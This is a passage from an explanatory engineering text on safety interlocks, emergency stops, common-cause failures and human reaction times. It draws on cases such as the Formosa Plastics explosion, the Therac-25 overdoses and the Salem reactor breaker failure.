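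Companies have also been testing relief valves less, from 11,212 tests in 2016 to fewer than half as many in 2025. They attribute the drop to adjusting each valve's test interval to its history and importance. The share of failed tests rose only from 1.9 to 2.2 percent. It should have roughly doubled if they had doubled the interval for every valve, so they probably extended it mostly for valves with good records.

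Unplanned delays are more worrying. Havtil (2026) reports in its English summary that the backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed platforms nearly doubled in a year, and that several platforms had not done safety-critical maintenance on schedule. If the overdue work includes proof tests, hidden failures will remain in place for longer than the calculations allow.

Designers who need a failure rate for a new plant can use records like these or calculate one from the parts inside a device. The consultancy exida, which does such calculations, warns that they can produce nonsense without good component data, and recommends constantly comparing them with failures in the field. IEC 61511, the main safety standard for process plants, requires data from similar devices in a similar environment, according to *On the Importance of Using Realistic Data for Safety System Calculations* (2021). That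 paper, which draws on about thirty thousand maintenance notifications from Norwegian oil and gas, also discusses the "bad actor", a single device that fails repeatedly. Including it in the data makes every similar device look worse than it is, but leaving it out may hide a fault in how the plant installs or maintains its equipment.

The notifications also went into *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021), a handbook from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. It gives separate failure rates for some sensors and valves according to features such as size and measuring principle. It also gives a range of uncertainty for the rates, which matters for a function like the one in the worked example, where a small error in the valve's failure rate determines whether the function reaches SIL 1 or SIL 2.

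### False trips

A drifting transmitter or a dirty lens can cause a false trip, or nuisance stop. Even if each transmitter trips falsely only once in 20 years, a plant with 200 transmitters that can each shut it down averages ten false trips a year.

Adding more sensors can make this better or worse, depending on how many must agree before the logic unit trips. The table uses the transmitter from the earlier example, tested yearly.

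| Arrangement | PFD of the sensors | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.002 | Whenever it gives a false signal |
| Two sensors, either can trip | 0.000006 | Twice as often |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 0.004 | Rare |
| Three sensors, any two must agree | 0.00002 | Rare |

Two sensors that can each trip the plant are the safest arrangement but cause the most false trips. Requiring both to agree nearly eliminates false trips but doubles the PFD of a single sensor, because a hidden failure in either one disables the trip. A two-out-of-three vote avoids most of both problems but needs a third sensor. The very low figures hold only if the sensors fail independently. In practice, a common-cause failure, such as a blocked pipe that feeds all three, would dominate. Voting among sensors also doesn't make the valve more reliable, and the valve remains the weakest part.

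A worker who has seen an interlock stop production many times for no reason may assume that a real trip is false too. In Illinois in 2004, an operator probably mistook a working interlock for a broken valve.

### The explosion at Formosa Plastics

Formosa's plant at Illiopolis made the plastic PVC from vinyl chloride, a highly flammable gas that the plant handled as a liquid under pressure. Workers mixed it with water in reactors and heated the mixture. After each batch, an operator washed out the empty reactor and opened a valve at the bottom to drain the water. An interlock kept this valve shut if the pressure in the reactor was above 10 pounds per square inch (psi).

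*Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007), the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, reconstructs what probably happened on the night of 23 April. An operator cleaning one reactor went down to the lower floor and walked to the wrong reactor, which was in the same position in another group of four. That reactor was in the middle of a batch, at about 70 psi, and its valve would not open. The operator, who likely thought the reactor held only washing water, disconnected the valve's air hoses and attached an emergency hose that bypassed the interlock. About 15,000 pounds (nearly 7 tonnes) of vinyl chloride escaped and exploded within minutes. Five workers died and three were seriously injured.

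If a reaction ran out of control, the plant's procedure called for operators to connect the reactor to an empty one so the pressure could spread between them. This would keep the relief valve from releasing vinyl chloride into the air, which the company would have had to report to the environmental regulator. But the pressure in such an emergency would be far above 10 psi, so the interlock would block the valve operators needed to open to connect the reactors. The previous owner, Borden Chemical, therefore provided emergency hoses that anyone could connect quickly by hand to bypass the interlock.

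A supervisor had to authorise each bypass but did not have to be present. The operator did not ask for authorisation, which had become harder to do after Formosa bought the plant in 2002 and removed the group leaders from each area, leaving one shift supervisor for the whole site. Operators on the lower floor did not normally carry radios, and the reactor's pressure reading was upstairs. No signal alerted anyone else that the interlock was off, so the workers who responded to the leak went to the reactor's controls to try to stop it and were still there when the gas ignited.

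The companies had several warnings. In 1992 hazard reviewers at Borden recommended replacing the hose with a bypass that needed a supervisor's key, but nobody installed it. In 1999 reviewers recognised that draining a live reactor could have severe consequences, but judged the existing interlock, procedures and training sufficient. Two months before the explosion, an operator at the plant used the hose without permission and emptied a working reactor into another tank. Formosa retrained its operators and set a deadline of 1 April for a redesigned bypass. Staff met several times but still had not agreed on a design when the explosion happened, 22 days after the deadline.

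This kind of failure does not appear in a PFD calculation. If staff bypass an interlock for 88 hours a year, it is out of action 1 percent of the time, which adds 0.01 to its PFD. That alone exceeds the PFD of the yearly-tested valve in the earlier example. At Illiopolis this estimate would have been too low, because the bypass did not happen at a random moment. The operator went to the wrong reactor, which created the danger and, when the valve stayed shut, gave the operator a reason to override the interlock. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that a modern analysis of the plant's layers of protection would probably not have counted the interlock as an independent layer.

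### How often workers defeat machine guards

On factory machines, workers bypass safeguards much more routinely. They tape a spare metal tongue into a gate switch, fix a magnet over a sensor or unscrew a fixed cover. The HVBG, then the federation of Germany's industrial accident insurers, published the first large study of how often this happens, *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006). It combined estimates from about a thousand safety experts with a closer look at some 200 machines. The experts estimated that workers had permanently defeated 14 percent of protective devices in metalworking companies and temporarily defeated another 23 percent (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006, *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*).

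The HVBG's successor, the DGUV, ran a new survey of 839 people, mostly safety professionals, between 2020 and 2022. *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, published in 2024, reports that respondents estimated workers had defeated safeguards on 27.2 percent of machines, 10 percent permanently and 17.2 percent temporarily. Permanent defeat is especially dangerous because it also affects people who do not know the safeguard has been defeated.

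The two surveys support the conclusion that defeat is common, but the fall from 37 to 27 percent does not establish that it has become less common. The first figure is a share of devices in metalworking, and the second is a share of machines across many industries. (The HVBG's own announcement, on the DGUV website, blurred this distinction by applying the 37 percent to machines.) In the wood and metal industries, the closest match to the 2006 sample, the new estimate was 39.6 percent of machines, though even this is not directly comparable because one machine can have several devices. Although 57 percent of respondents thought that the problem had become less common over the past decade, both surveys rely on experts' impressions, and the DGUV recruited its respondents partly through safety trade fairs and social media.

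A quarter of the DGUV's respondents knew of an accident that a defeated safeguard had caused at a company where they worked or advised. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022), a news item from a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, puts the number of injuries from such accidents in Germany at about 10,000 a year, some of them fatal.

Workers mostly defeat safeguards to do work that the safeguards obstruct. In the later survey, 63 percent of respondents named troubleshooting as one of the tasks where this happened most, 52 percent named setting up and 51 percent named repair. In all three, someone often needs to watch a moving part closely, which a closed gate prevents. Lüken and colleagues found that some machines had operating modes that workers could not use without defeating a safeguard. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), an article in a German newsletter on safety standards,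 notes that this problem also affected recent machines on a large scale.

Lost production adds to the pressure to defeat guards. A worker who does so often works faster and faces no penalty. Half of the DGUV's respondents said that a manager had known about a case of defeat at their company. Where managers tolerated the practice, respondents estimated that it affected 33 percent of machines, compared with 23 percent elsewhere. At these companies, 37 percent of respondents reported an accident, compared with 18 percent elsewhere. The tolerant companies also paid less attention to the problem in training and when buying machines, so the managers' attitude may not explain the whole difference. A fifth of respondents had seen a manufacturer's staff defeat safeguards, and some reported that new machines had arrived with a substitute actuator for the gate switch.

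### Making bypasses harder and less tempting

Designers can make a switch harder to bypass. A coded radio tag prevents a worker from fooling the switch with a spare magnet, and a hidden or riveted switch is harder to remove. The controller can also check whether the switch's signals fit the job. If the job requires opening the gate at every tool change but the switch has signaled "closed" for a week, the controller can block the next cycle.

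Such measures block particular tricks but don't remove the worker's reason for bypassing the guard. A determined worker can still unscrew a coded switch and its tag and fasten them together beside the machine. KANBrief therefore argues for reducing the incentive. In the welding cell, a setup mode could let the technician open the gate and hold an enabling device while watching the arm move slowly. Before building a machine, designers can use the DGUV's assessment matrix to judge how tempting a safeguard is to bypass.

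Some indirect evidence supports this approach. In the later German survey, 45 percent of respondents said workers frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, such as interlocked gates, but only 15 percent said so of devices such as light curtains and two-hand controls. The DGUV attributes the difference to how much each gets in the way. However, companies use light curtains and gates for different jobs, so convenience may not be the only cause.

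Asked what prevents defeat, 72 percent of the survey's respondents chose "intelligent" safeguards, such as cameras that can distinguish people from machinery and controllers that detect tampering. Another option, a clear commitment from management, was chosen by 67 percent, and 54 percent chose switches that are harder to defeat. These are opinions, and neither German survey compared similar machines with and without a given measure, so it remains unclear how much any of these measures reduces defeat.

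Banning bypasses in process plants would be impractical, since staff may need one to test or repair a transmitter without a shutdown. So guidance cited by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board calls for a time limit on each bypass, closer monitoring of the process while the interlock is off, and a record that reaches everyone affected. Other guidance adds keyed switches or passwords. After the explosion at Illiopolis, Formosa's other PVC plants began to require a manager's signature and alternative safeguards for each bypass, and a review every 24 hours. The board concluded that such a policy, together with physical control over the emergency hoses, would probably have prevented the deaths at Illiopolis.

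Physical locks depend on how people use them. At Formosa's plant in Delaware City, each reactor's bottom valve had two locks. The cleaning operator held one key and a control room operator held the other, so opening a valve was meant to take two people. In May 2005 the control room operator handed over the second key without leaving the control room, as the plant's policy required. The cleaning operator went to the wrong reactor, opened both locks and released about 2,500 pounds of vinyl chloride.

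## Why the stop is kept apart from the control software

Once one operator at Delaware City held both keys, a single mistake about which reactor was empty led that operator to open both locks. Similarly, a single software fault can disable both a machine's controls and its emergency stop if they share software, so engineers keep the stop separate from the control software.

Separation also makes the stop easier to verify. A relay circuit or a short safety program is small enough for engineers to examine thoroughly, which is rarely true of the software that runs a whole machine. A company can also change the control software, or retrain a learned controller, without proving again that the stop works.

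### How shared causes change the arithmetic

Suppose a limit in the control software and a separate trip each fail once in 100 demands. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail on the same demand is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each protection's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as an overheated cabinet or a mistake in a shared specification. Engineers call this share the beta factor, β. If p is the chance that one protection fails, the chance that both fail is about:

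β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

With β at 0.1 and p at 0.01, shared causes contribute 0.001 to the probability that both protections fail, and coincidence adds 0.00008. Both therefore fail about once in 1,000 demands, roughly ten times the rate given by simple multiplication.

| Failures with a shared cause | Each protection fails | Both fail together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 percent | 1 in 100 | 1 in 3,400 |
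| 10 percent | 1 in 100 | 1 in 930 |
| 20 percent | 1 in 100 | 1 in 480 |
| 10 percent | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 9,900 |

Adding a third protection barely helps if the same cause can disable all three, so a designer gains more by removing that cause. If each protection fails once in 100 demands, three unrelated ones would all fail together once in a million demands. But if 10 percent of each protection's failures come from a shared cause, all three fail together about once in 1,000 demands, which is roughly the rate for two.

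The figures of 2 and 10 percent are the conventional values used in the Siemens calculations described earlier. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) instead bases its beta factors on operating experience in the petroleum industry. Neither approach suits two protections that run the same program, because both copies make the same mistake when given the same inputs. The beta factor for software errors is therefore close to 100 percent.

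### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that treated tumours with electrons or X-rays. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) trace how its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), came to rely on software for safety. The earlier Therac-6 and Therac-20 could work without a computer, which was added only for convenience, and they kept their hardware interlocks. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer and decided not to duplicate all of those interlocks.

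AECL's March 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, with no justification. Between June 1985 and January 1987, when eleven machines were in use, six patients received massive overdoses.

The best-documented accidents happened in Tyler, Texas. On 21 March 1986 an operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake, quickly changed it to "e" for electrons and turned on the beam. One part of the program had already used the first entry to set the beam for X-rays. Another part used the correction to move the turntable, which puts equipment in the beam's path, to the electron position. The software apparently did not check that the two settings matched.

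The machine shut down with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose of 6 units out of the 202 requested. The operator, used to harmless interruptions, pressed the key to proceed, and the beam fired again. The video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken, so the operator did not know anything was wrong until the patient pounded on the door. Simulations later estimated the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180. The patient died five months later. A second patient was overdosed the same way on 11 April and died within three weeks.

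An interlock shut off the beam after 0.3 seconds, but the beam had already done the damage. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault until the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, explained that the operator had to edit the entries quickly.

The older Therac-20 comes close to a controlled test of the argument for independence, because it contained the same bug as the Therac-25. At a radiation therapy school in Chicago, fuses and breakers on a Therac-20 had been tripping ever since the school acquired it, sometimes three times a week when new students were practising. After the Tyler accidents, the physicist Frank Borger found that certain editing sequences blew the fuses, and that the shared bug was responsible. But the Therac-20 had independent circuits that monitored the scanning of the electron beam and kept the beam from turning on when the fault occurred. Leveson and Turner found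 that the bug, which had killed patients in Texas, was therefore only a nuisance on the Chicago machine.

The Therac-20's hardware interlocks had also hidden the bug. Nobody had traced the blown fuses to the software, and AECL reused the routines in the Therac-25, which lacked the circuits that had made their faults harmless. Leveson and Turner therefore treat safety as a quality of the whole system, not of the software itself. Interlocks may be the reason a program has run for years without an accident.

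After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a microswitch, modified the machines and told users that its analysis indicated they were safer by at least five orders of magnitude. Three months later a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed burns, and the hospital's staff wrongly discounted an overdose, partly because of that figure.

Leveson and Turner fault AECL's software engineering and its slow response to reports of injuries, as well as the missing interlocks. But circuits like those on the Therac-20 could have prevented the Tyler deaths even with the bug in place, and AECL's eventual redesign included hardware safeguards against software errors. In *The Therac-25*, an article written 30 years after the accidents, Leveson observes that where machines still have hardware backups, software often controls them.

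### The shutdown failure at Salem

The failure at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey was mechanical. Electromagnets hold the control rods above the reactor core, and the electromagnets' current passes through two circuit breakers in series. If either breaker opens, the rods drop and stop the chain reaction. Each breaker had an undervoltage attachment, which opens the breaker when the protection system cuts the voltage to the attachment.

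On 25 February 1983 the water level in one of the steam generators at the Salem 1 nuclear reactor fell too low. The protection system correctly signalled a shutdown, but neither of the two breakers that should have shut the reactor down opened. Operators shut it down by hand 25 seconds later, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The latches in both breakers' undervoltage attachments had stuck, which the NRC attributed to wear from improper maintenance. The second breaker gave no extra protection because the same maintenance problem had disabled both.

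The manual control worked because it also operated each breaker's shunt trip, a different release device. An undervoltage attachment is fail-safe because it trips the breaker when power is lost. A shunt trip needs power to act, so it would be the worse choice on its own. Fitting both protects against a dead power supply and a stuck latch.

The breakers had already failed in the same way three days earlier. Operators shut the reactor down by hand then too, and the investigation focused on why they had needed to. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*, instruments and computer data had recorded that the breakers did not respond to the automatic signal, but nobody noticed and the plant restarted. As with the fuses on the Therac-20, a working backup had hidden a serious fault. The reactor was at only 12 percent power during the second failure, and the 25-second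 delay could have been far more dangerous at full power. The NRC fined the owners $850,000, its largest fine until then.

An NRC task force proposed adding a diverse shutdown system to Westinghouse reactors. At a meeting about the proposal, W. Kerr asked how this would address a failure that the task force had blamed on poor maintenance and management. The objection is reasonable, because people who neglect one device may also neglect its backup. Diversity helps only to the extent that the two devices do not deteriorate in the same way at the same time.

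Failure data from 1984 to 1995 give an idea of how much a second release device can add. NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, published in June 2026, reproduces the following estimates for reactor trip breakers:

| Part | Estimated failures |
|---|---|
| Undervoltage trip | 1 in 2,400 demands |
| Shunt trip | 1 in 3,000 demands |
| Breaker mechanism | 1 in 65,000 demands |
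| Whole breaker | 1 in 65,000 demands |

If the two release devices failed independently, both would fail together about once in 7 million demands. The estimate for the whole breaker appears to be based on this assumption, since it nearly equals the estimate for the mechanism that both devices have to move. But if a tenth of the undervoltage device's failures also disabled the shunt trip, as might happen with bad maintenance, the whole breaker would fail about once in 18,000 demands.

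### Diversity rules for reactors

Reactor protection systems have several redundant channels, which guard well against random failures but poorly against a design error if every channel runs the same program. NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), the guidance for staff who review digital systems, explains that testing cannot rule out such errors, because all but fairly simple digital systems have too many ways to fail to be tested fully.

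The NRC therefore requires applicants to assume that a common-cause failure has disabled the digital system and to work out what would happen to the plant. Dorman (2022), in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation and Control*, writes that there is not enough experience to quantify the probability of such failures with confidence. For the most important systems, an applicant cannot rely on the argument that careful programming has made the failure unlikely. One accepted method sets the probability of the failure at 1 and calculates how much more often the reactor core would be damaged. If the increase is less than one in a million per year, the NRC treats the failure as not significant for risk.

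For significant failures, the applicant must either show that other measures are adequate or provide a diverse means of protection that the same cause is unlikely to disable. The diverse means can be automatic or manual and can perform a different function, as long as it deals with the danger in time.

Veil (2023), in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation and Control*, sets out a further requirement that displays and manual controls in the main control room be independent of the digital system and different in design, so that operators can still start critical safety functions such as stopping the nuclear reaction, cooling the core and sealing the containment. The displays and controls do not have to be hardwired, so a second computer system of a different design can qualify.

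Where the manual controls connect matters more. The NRC gives the example of connecting them to the safety equipment downstream of anything the common-cause failure could affect. A button on a separate panel offers little protection if its signal passes through the computer that has failed. Applicants must also show that operators can carry out the action reliably, and must cover it in procedures and training.

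The Nuclear Energy Institute, the US industry's trade association, wanted to let applicants use risk calculations for the manual controls as well. Dorman rejected this as impractical because, without such controls, operators could not run the critical functions by hand after a digital failure. The NRC's commissioners kept the requirement in 2023 but added that an applicant may propose a different approach if the plant's design is comparably safe.

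Both sides can cite operating experience. The NRC's 2026 report reviews an industry study of digital failures at US plants from 1987 to 2006. Of 49 events in safety-related systems, 27 involved a defect shared by redundant channels, yet none disabled a whole system. The software problem that came closest was an automatic self-test that could have blocked the signals for emergency cooling under certain conditions, though operators could have responded manually. Shared defects are evidently widespread, but safety systems have to act so seldom that their clean record is weak evidence that those defects would rarely disable a system when it was needed.

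### Separation in process plants

IEC 61511, the process-safety standard, allows some sharing between ordinary control and the safety system. If a company has not built its control system to the standard, it must keep the safety system separate enough that the control system cannot compromise it. The standard also lets a company claim no more than a tenfold reduction in risk from ordinary control as a layer of protection.

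The standard also prohibits control and protection from sharing a device whose failure would both create a danger and disable the protection against it, unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. Suppose that a single pressure transmitter serves both the control loop and the automatic trip, and that it sticks at a low reading. The control loop lets the pressure rise, and the trip does not act because it receives the same low reading.

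Such sharing can make unprotected overpressure much more frequent. If the control loop fails once in ten years and an independent trip has a probability of failure on demand of 0.01, the vessel exceeds its pressure limit without protection once in 1,000 years. If one in ten of the control failures comes from a transmitter shared with the trip, and so disables the trip too, that happens about once in 92 years.

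Separation also helps protect against deliberate interference, because an intruder can disable several protections at once, while accidental failures would have to coincide by chance. In 2017 intruders compromised a networked safety controller at an industrial plant. A relief valve or a plain relay circuit has no network connection for an intruder to use. ISA's *Cybersecurity Related to the Safety Lifecycle* (2024) gives guidance on accounting for deliberate interference throughout the design and operation of safety systems.

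### The case for integrating safety and control

Complete separation has become uncommon even in conventional factories. Many safety controllers run a certified safety program and the ordinary control program in the same unit. Typically, the unit processes the safety program in two different ways, compares the results and switches off its outputs if they differ. The ordinary program cannot override the safety program. An integrated controller needs less wiring than separate units, can report exactly which contact has failed, and makes it easier to slow a machine down, whereas a relay can only stop it.

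Certification standards require developers to trace each safety requirement through design and testing, which AECL did not do for the Therac-25. Supporters of integration can also point to Salem, where separate, purely mechanical devices failed together.

The best argument against keeping the stop separate is that a simple stop circuit has little information, so it must act whenever there might be danger. Workers tend to bypass safeguards that interrupt them too often. A safety system that tracked where people were could intervene less and might give workers less reason to bypass it.

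The chipmaker NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics, a platform that combines AI computing and safety functions, in 2026. Amit Goel, who oversees robotics partnerships at the company, told the *Wall Street Journal*, in an article carried by Mint, that a robot's "safety brain" and "functional brain" have to communicate often and in much more detail. In the same article, Samuel Reeves, chief executive of the safety-equipment company Fort Robotics, said robots need trustworthy data on where a person is and in what pose.

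NVIDIA's main example is an autonomous forklift that loads trailers. Its onboard safety sensors can mistake cargo and trailer walls for obstacles, so the forklift slows to a crawl or stops. To prevent this, cameras around the loading area feed an AI system that tracks people and vehicles. The system mutes the onboard safety functions while the forklift is inside the trailer and the area is clear, and turns them back on when a worker steps into the area. A separate monitor checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike those in the training data, and restores the onboard functions if it detects a problem.

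The final decision comes from a simple program on an isolated part of the chip with its own power, clock, inputs and outputs. NVIDIA says this hardware is capable of SIL 3, and the certification company TÜV Rheinland has inspected the forklift concept.

Isolation protects the decision program from a crash in the AI software, but not from wrong information. If the cameras miss a worker, the decision program will correctly follow its rules and leave the forklift's safety functions off. The monitor should detect a dark or blurred image, but the AI system may also miss someone in a clear, ordinary one.

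When rich data can only add reasons to stop, the worst they can cause is a nuisance stop. If they can also cancel a safeguard, whatever produces them becomes part of the safety function and has to be as reliable as the safeguard it replaces. Suppose workers enter the loading area 20 times a day while the safety functions are off, and the cameras miss one entry in 100,000. The cameras would then miss someone about once every 14 years, whereas a protective stop at the weak end of PL d has a dangerous failure about once every 114 years. Not every missed worker would be in the forklift's way, but the gap is large. NVIDIA's announcement doesn't give the cameras' actual miss rate.

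An integrated platform can still have a separate emergency stop. On many robots, as in the NRC's example for manual controls, the button can act on the motor drives downstream of the AI chip. The platform can then use any available data to manage speed and protective stops, and a fault in it cannot block the button. This is harder to arrange for a humanoid, which may fall if it loses power.

### Simplex designs and runtime assurance

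A simplex design, also called runtime assurance, lets complex software drive the machine but allows a simpler controller to take over. The simple controller does less, perhaps only braking or holding a position, but engineers can verify that it keeps the machine safe if it takes over within a known set of conditions. A monitor repeatedly checks whether the machine is about to leave that set, and if so hands control to the simple controller. Engineers don't have to verify the complex software, provided that it cannot alter the monitor or the simple controller.

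For a cart approaching a wall, the monitor has to assume that the complex software will accelerate as hard as it can until the next check. It must therefore take over while the distance to the wall is still at least:

d = v × T + a × T² ÷ 2 + (v + a × T)² ÷ (2 × b)

Here v is the cart's speed, T the time between checks, a its maximum acceleration and b its braking rate. If the cart is moving at 1 metre per second, a and b are both 2 metres per second squared, and the monitor checks every 0.05 seconds, the monitor has to take control 36 centimetres from the wall. Braking alone takes 25 centimetres. If the monitor checks only every 0.2 seconds, the distance grows to 73 centimetres.

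Unlike an emergency stop, the simple controller can keep the motors powered, which suits a machine that would fall or crash without them. It also acts without waiting for a person. But it depends on more parts than an emergency stop does. Both controllers share the motors, the power supply and often the sensors, so a wrong distance reading can cause errors in both the monitor and the complex software.

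The verification also holds only if the machine behaves as the engineers assumed. If a wet floor halves the cart's braking rate, the cart needs up to 30 centimetres more to stop than the monitor allowed, and it hits the wall even though the simple controller took over on time. Designers can assume weaker brakes, but the simple controller will then interrupt normal work more often.

NVIDIA's forklift also falls back on simpler protection when the AI system has trouble, but it uses information from the complex software to determine when that protection may act. In a simplex design, a simple monitor controls when the complex software may act.

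## The person at the button

A simplex monitor checks the machine at fixed intervals, so engineers can calculate the longest delay before it acts. An emergency stop depends on a person, whose reaction time varies and who may not act at all. Engineers can still treat that person as a component of the stop and measure their delay and error rate. Researchers did this in the 1980s, when technicians often had to work within reach of robot arms to program them.

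### A model of the human response

Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, divide the response into three steps. The person perceives that the arm is moving dangerously, decides whether to press the stop, and moves a hand to the button. The total time is the sum of the three:

T = Tp + Td + Tm

An arm at distance d approaching at speed v makes contact after a time of d ÷ v. (The paper prints this fraction upside down.) At 25 centimetres per second, an arm 30 centimetres away arrives in 1.2 seconds. The person has to complete all three steps early enough for the machine to stop within that time. Contact can therefore happen because the person responds too late or wrongly decides that the movement is harmless, and the total risk is the sum of the two probabilities.

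Perception typically takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, but the model allows about 300 for a barely noticeable movement. The time depends on the arm's size, speed and contrast with the background, and on what else the person is doing. Helander and colleagues expected this last factor to be the hardest to quantify.

For the reach they use Fitts' law, under which a movement takes longer the farther away and the smaller its target is:

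Tm = I × log₂(D ÷ S + 0.5)

D is the distance from the hand to the button, S is the button's width and I is a constant of about 70 to 120 milliseconds. For a button 4 centimetres wide and 30 centimetres from the hand, the logarithm is 3, so the reach takes 0.21 to 0.36 seconds.

### Missed signals and the cost of a false stop

A worker who sees a welding arm swing wide may be watching a fault or an ordinary part of the program. Helander and colleagues describe the decision whether to stop the machine using signal detection theory, which covers how observers pick out a signal from similar-looking noise. The worker can stop a dangerous movement (a hit), fail to stop one (a miss), stop a safe movement (a false alarm) or rightly leave a safe movement alone.

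How readily the worker should press depends on how common dangerous movements are and what each mistake costs. If p is the share of movements that are dangerous, the best threshold is roughly:

β = ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (cost of a false stop ÷ cost of a miss)

The worker should press when a dangerous movement is at least β times as likely as a safe one to produce what they see. The theory's other quantity, d′, measures how different dangerous and safe movements look to the worker. The table assumes that a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false stop and that d′ is 3. At that value, the two kinds of movement look clearly different on average, but some dangerous movements look like safe ones.

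| Dangerous movements | β | Dangerous movements missed | Safe movements stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 7% | 7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 23% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 51% | 0.1% |

As danger becomes rarer, a worker who weighs the consequences perfectly misses a larger share of it. In the first row, the worker would stop the robot about once every 15 movements, nearly always when there was no danger, and no factory would put up with that.

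People tend to choose less extreme thresholds than the formula gives. An operator who set the threshold halfway between 1 and 100 would miss 42 percent of the dangerous movements in the last row instead of 51 percent.

More trouble from a false stop raises β, just as rarer danger does. If restarting the robot took ten times as much effort, β would be ten times higher. Helander and colleagues warn that workers may miss real dangers if they expect trouble over the restart or feel pressure to keep the line moving. ISO addresses the same problem by requiring that nobody should have to weigh the consequences before pressing the button.

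Managers can lower that cost through their instructions and their reaction to false stops. Better lighting, better contrast or training can make dangerous movements easier to recognise. In the last row of the table, a tenfold cut in the cost of a false stop would reduce misses from 51 to 23 percent, while raising d′ from 3 to 4 instead would reduce them to 20 percent. These percentages only illustrate the theory, and applying it to a real cell would require measuring d′ there.

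*A Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast* (1988) studied missed signals and the consequences of deciding whether to press the button, as well as robot speed. Nine men aged 20 to 30 watched a robot arm move at several slow speeds and pressed a button when it passed its expected stopping point. The experiment measured how far the arm overran and how often the men failed to respond to a movement they should have noticed.

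*Safe manual control of slow-moving industrial robots* (1987) suggests that the main problem for technicians may be noticing an unexpected movement at all, because their work demands so much of their attention. Of 36 robot injuries in Sweden, 27 happened to people who were adjusting, repairing or programming something.

### How far the arm travels before someone stops it

Japan's guideline of 14 centimetres per second for programming a robot at close range is based on an experiment that Sugimoto and colleagues published in 1984. According to *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations* (Helander and Karwan, 1987), eleven people held down a button that should have made a robot arm rise, but the arm came towards them, as if they had pressed the wrong button, and they had to let go to stop it. (In a shorter paper, Helander and colleagues write that the participants pressed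 a stop button.) The participants took 0.53 seconds on average to react, or 1.42 seconds with two standard deviations added to allow for slow responses.

At 14 centimetres per second, an arm travels 20 centimetres in 1.42 seconds. At the more widely used limit of 25 centimetres per second, it travels:

1.42 × 25 = 35.5 centimetres

Sugimoto and colleagues assumed that a technician's face might be 20 to 30 centimetres from the arm, close enough to see the work clearly. At 25 centimetres per second, the arm would hit a technician who responded that slowly, although an average response would stop it after 13 centimetres. The machine's own stopping distance at this speed was less than 4 centimetres in the earlier estimate for Standard Bots' arm, so the person's response accounts for about nine-tenths of the total.

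Even an allowance of 1.42 seconds may be too short. The standard deviation was about 0.45 seconds, nearly as large as the average. If the times had followed a bell curve, about one response in nine would have come before the arm moved. The times probably had a long tail of slow responses instead, so more than the usual 2 percent may have been over two standard deviations above the average.

Etherton (1987), in *Systems Considerations on Robot End Effector Speed as a Risk Factor*, presents 25 centimetres per second as a robot speed at which people could recognise a danger and react to it. Helander and Karwan call the same limit arbitrary and note that the American testing organisation Underwriters Laboratories had proposed about 15 centimetres per second. Beauchamp (1989), in *A study of human performance*, tested nine students and industrial workers and recommended 17 centimetres per second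 for robots without an enabling device.

A lower speed helps less than simple arithmetic suggests, because people take longer to notice a slow movement. In a pilot experiment, Helander and colleagues had nine men aged 20 to 60 watch an arm move back and forth to a target. In each trial the arm made 20 to 30 movements and overshot the target on three of them, and the men had to hit a large palm button each time it overshot.

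| Arm speed | Average reaction time | Average overrun |
|---|---|---|
| 15 cm per second | 0.40 seconds | 6 cm |
| 25 cm per second | 0.31 seconds | about 7.5 cm |
| 45 cm per second | 0.25 seconds | 10.9 cm |

Tripling the arm's speed less than doubled the overrun, but the slower arm left more time to spare. At 15 centimetres per second, an arm 20 centimetres away takes 1.33 seconds to arrive, about 0.9 seconds longer than the average man took to react. At 45 centimetres per second it takes 0.44 seconds, which is 0.2 seconds longer than the average man's reaction time at that speed.

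People also stand closer to slow arms. Helander and Karwan report that when the researcher Nagamachi asked students to stand as close to an approaching arm as they thought safe, the median distance was 19.5 centimetres when the arm moved at 46 centimetres per second, but only 1.3 centimetres when it moved at 14. The slow arm would have covered that gap in a tenth of a second, before anyone could react. In another of Nagamachi's experiments, students judged it completely safe to pick up a part from under an arm that had paused for three or four seconds, which Nagamachi considered a misjudgement. Helander and Karwan suspect that being in a laboratory made students more likely to give that answer, and that working operators might have been more careful.

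It is hard to tell why a robot arm is standing still. Someone may have pressed the emergency stop or paused it, or it may have broken down, finished its job or reached a point where its program waits for a signal. A worker looking at the arm may not be able to tell whether it has no power or is about to move.

Speed still seems to strongly affect how people feel about a robot. In *Effects of Robot Arm Design and Movement Speed During Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), a virtual reality experiment with 56 people, faster arms caused more surprise and fear. The experiment did not test how quickly people could press a stop button. But if slow arms cause less alarm, that may partly explain why people stand too close to them.

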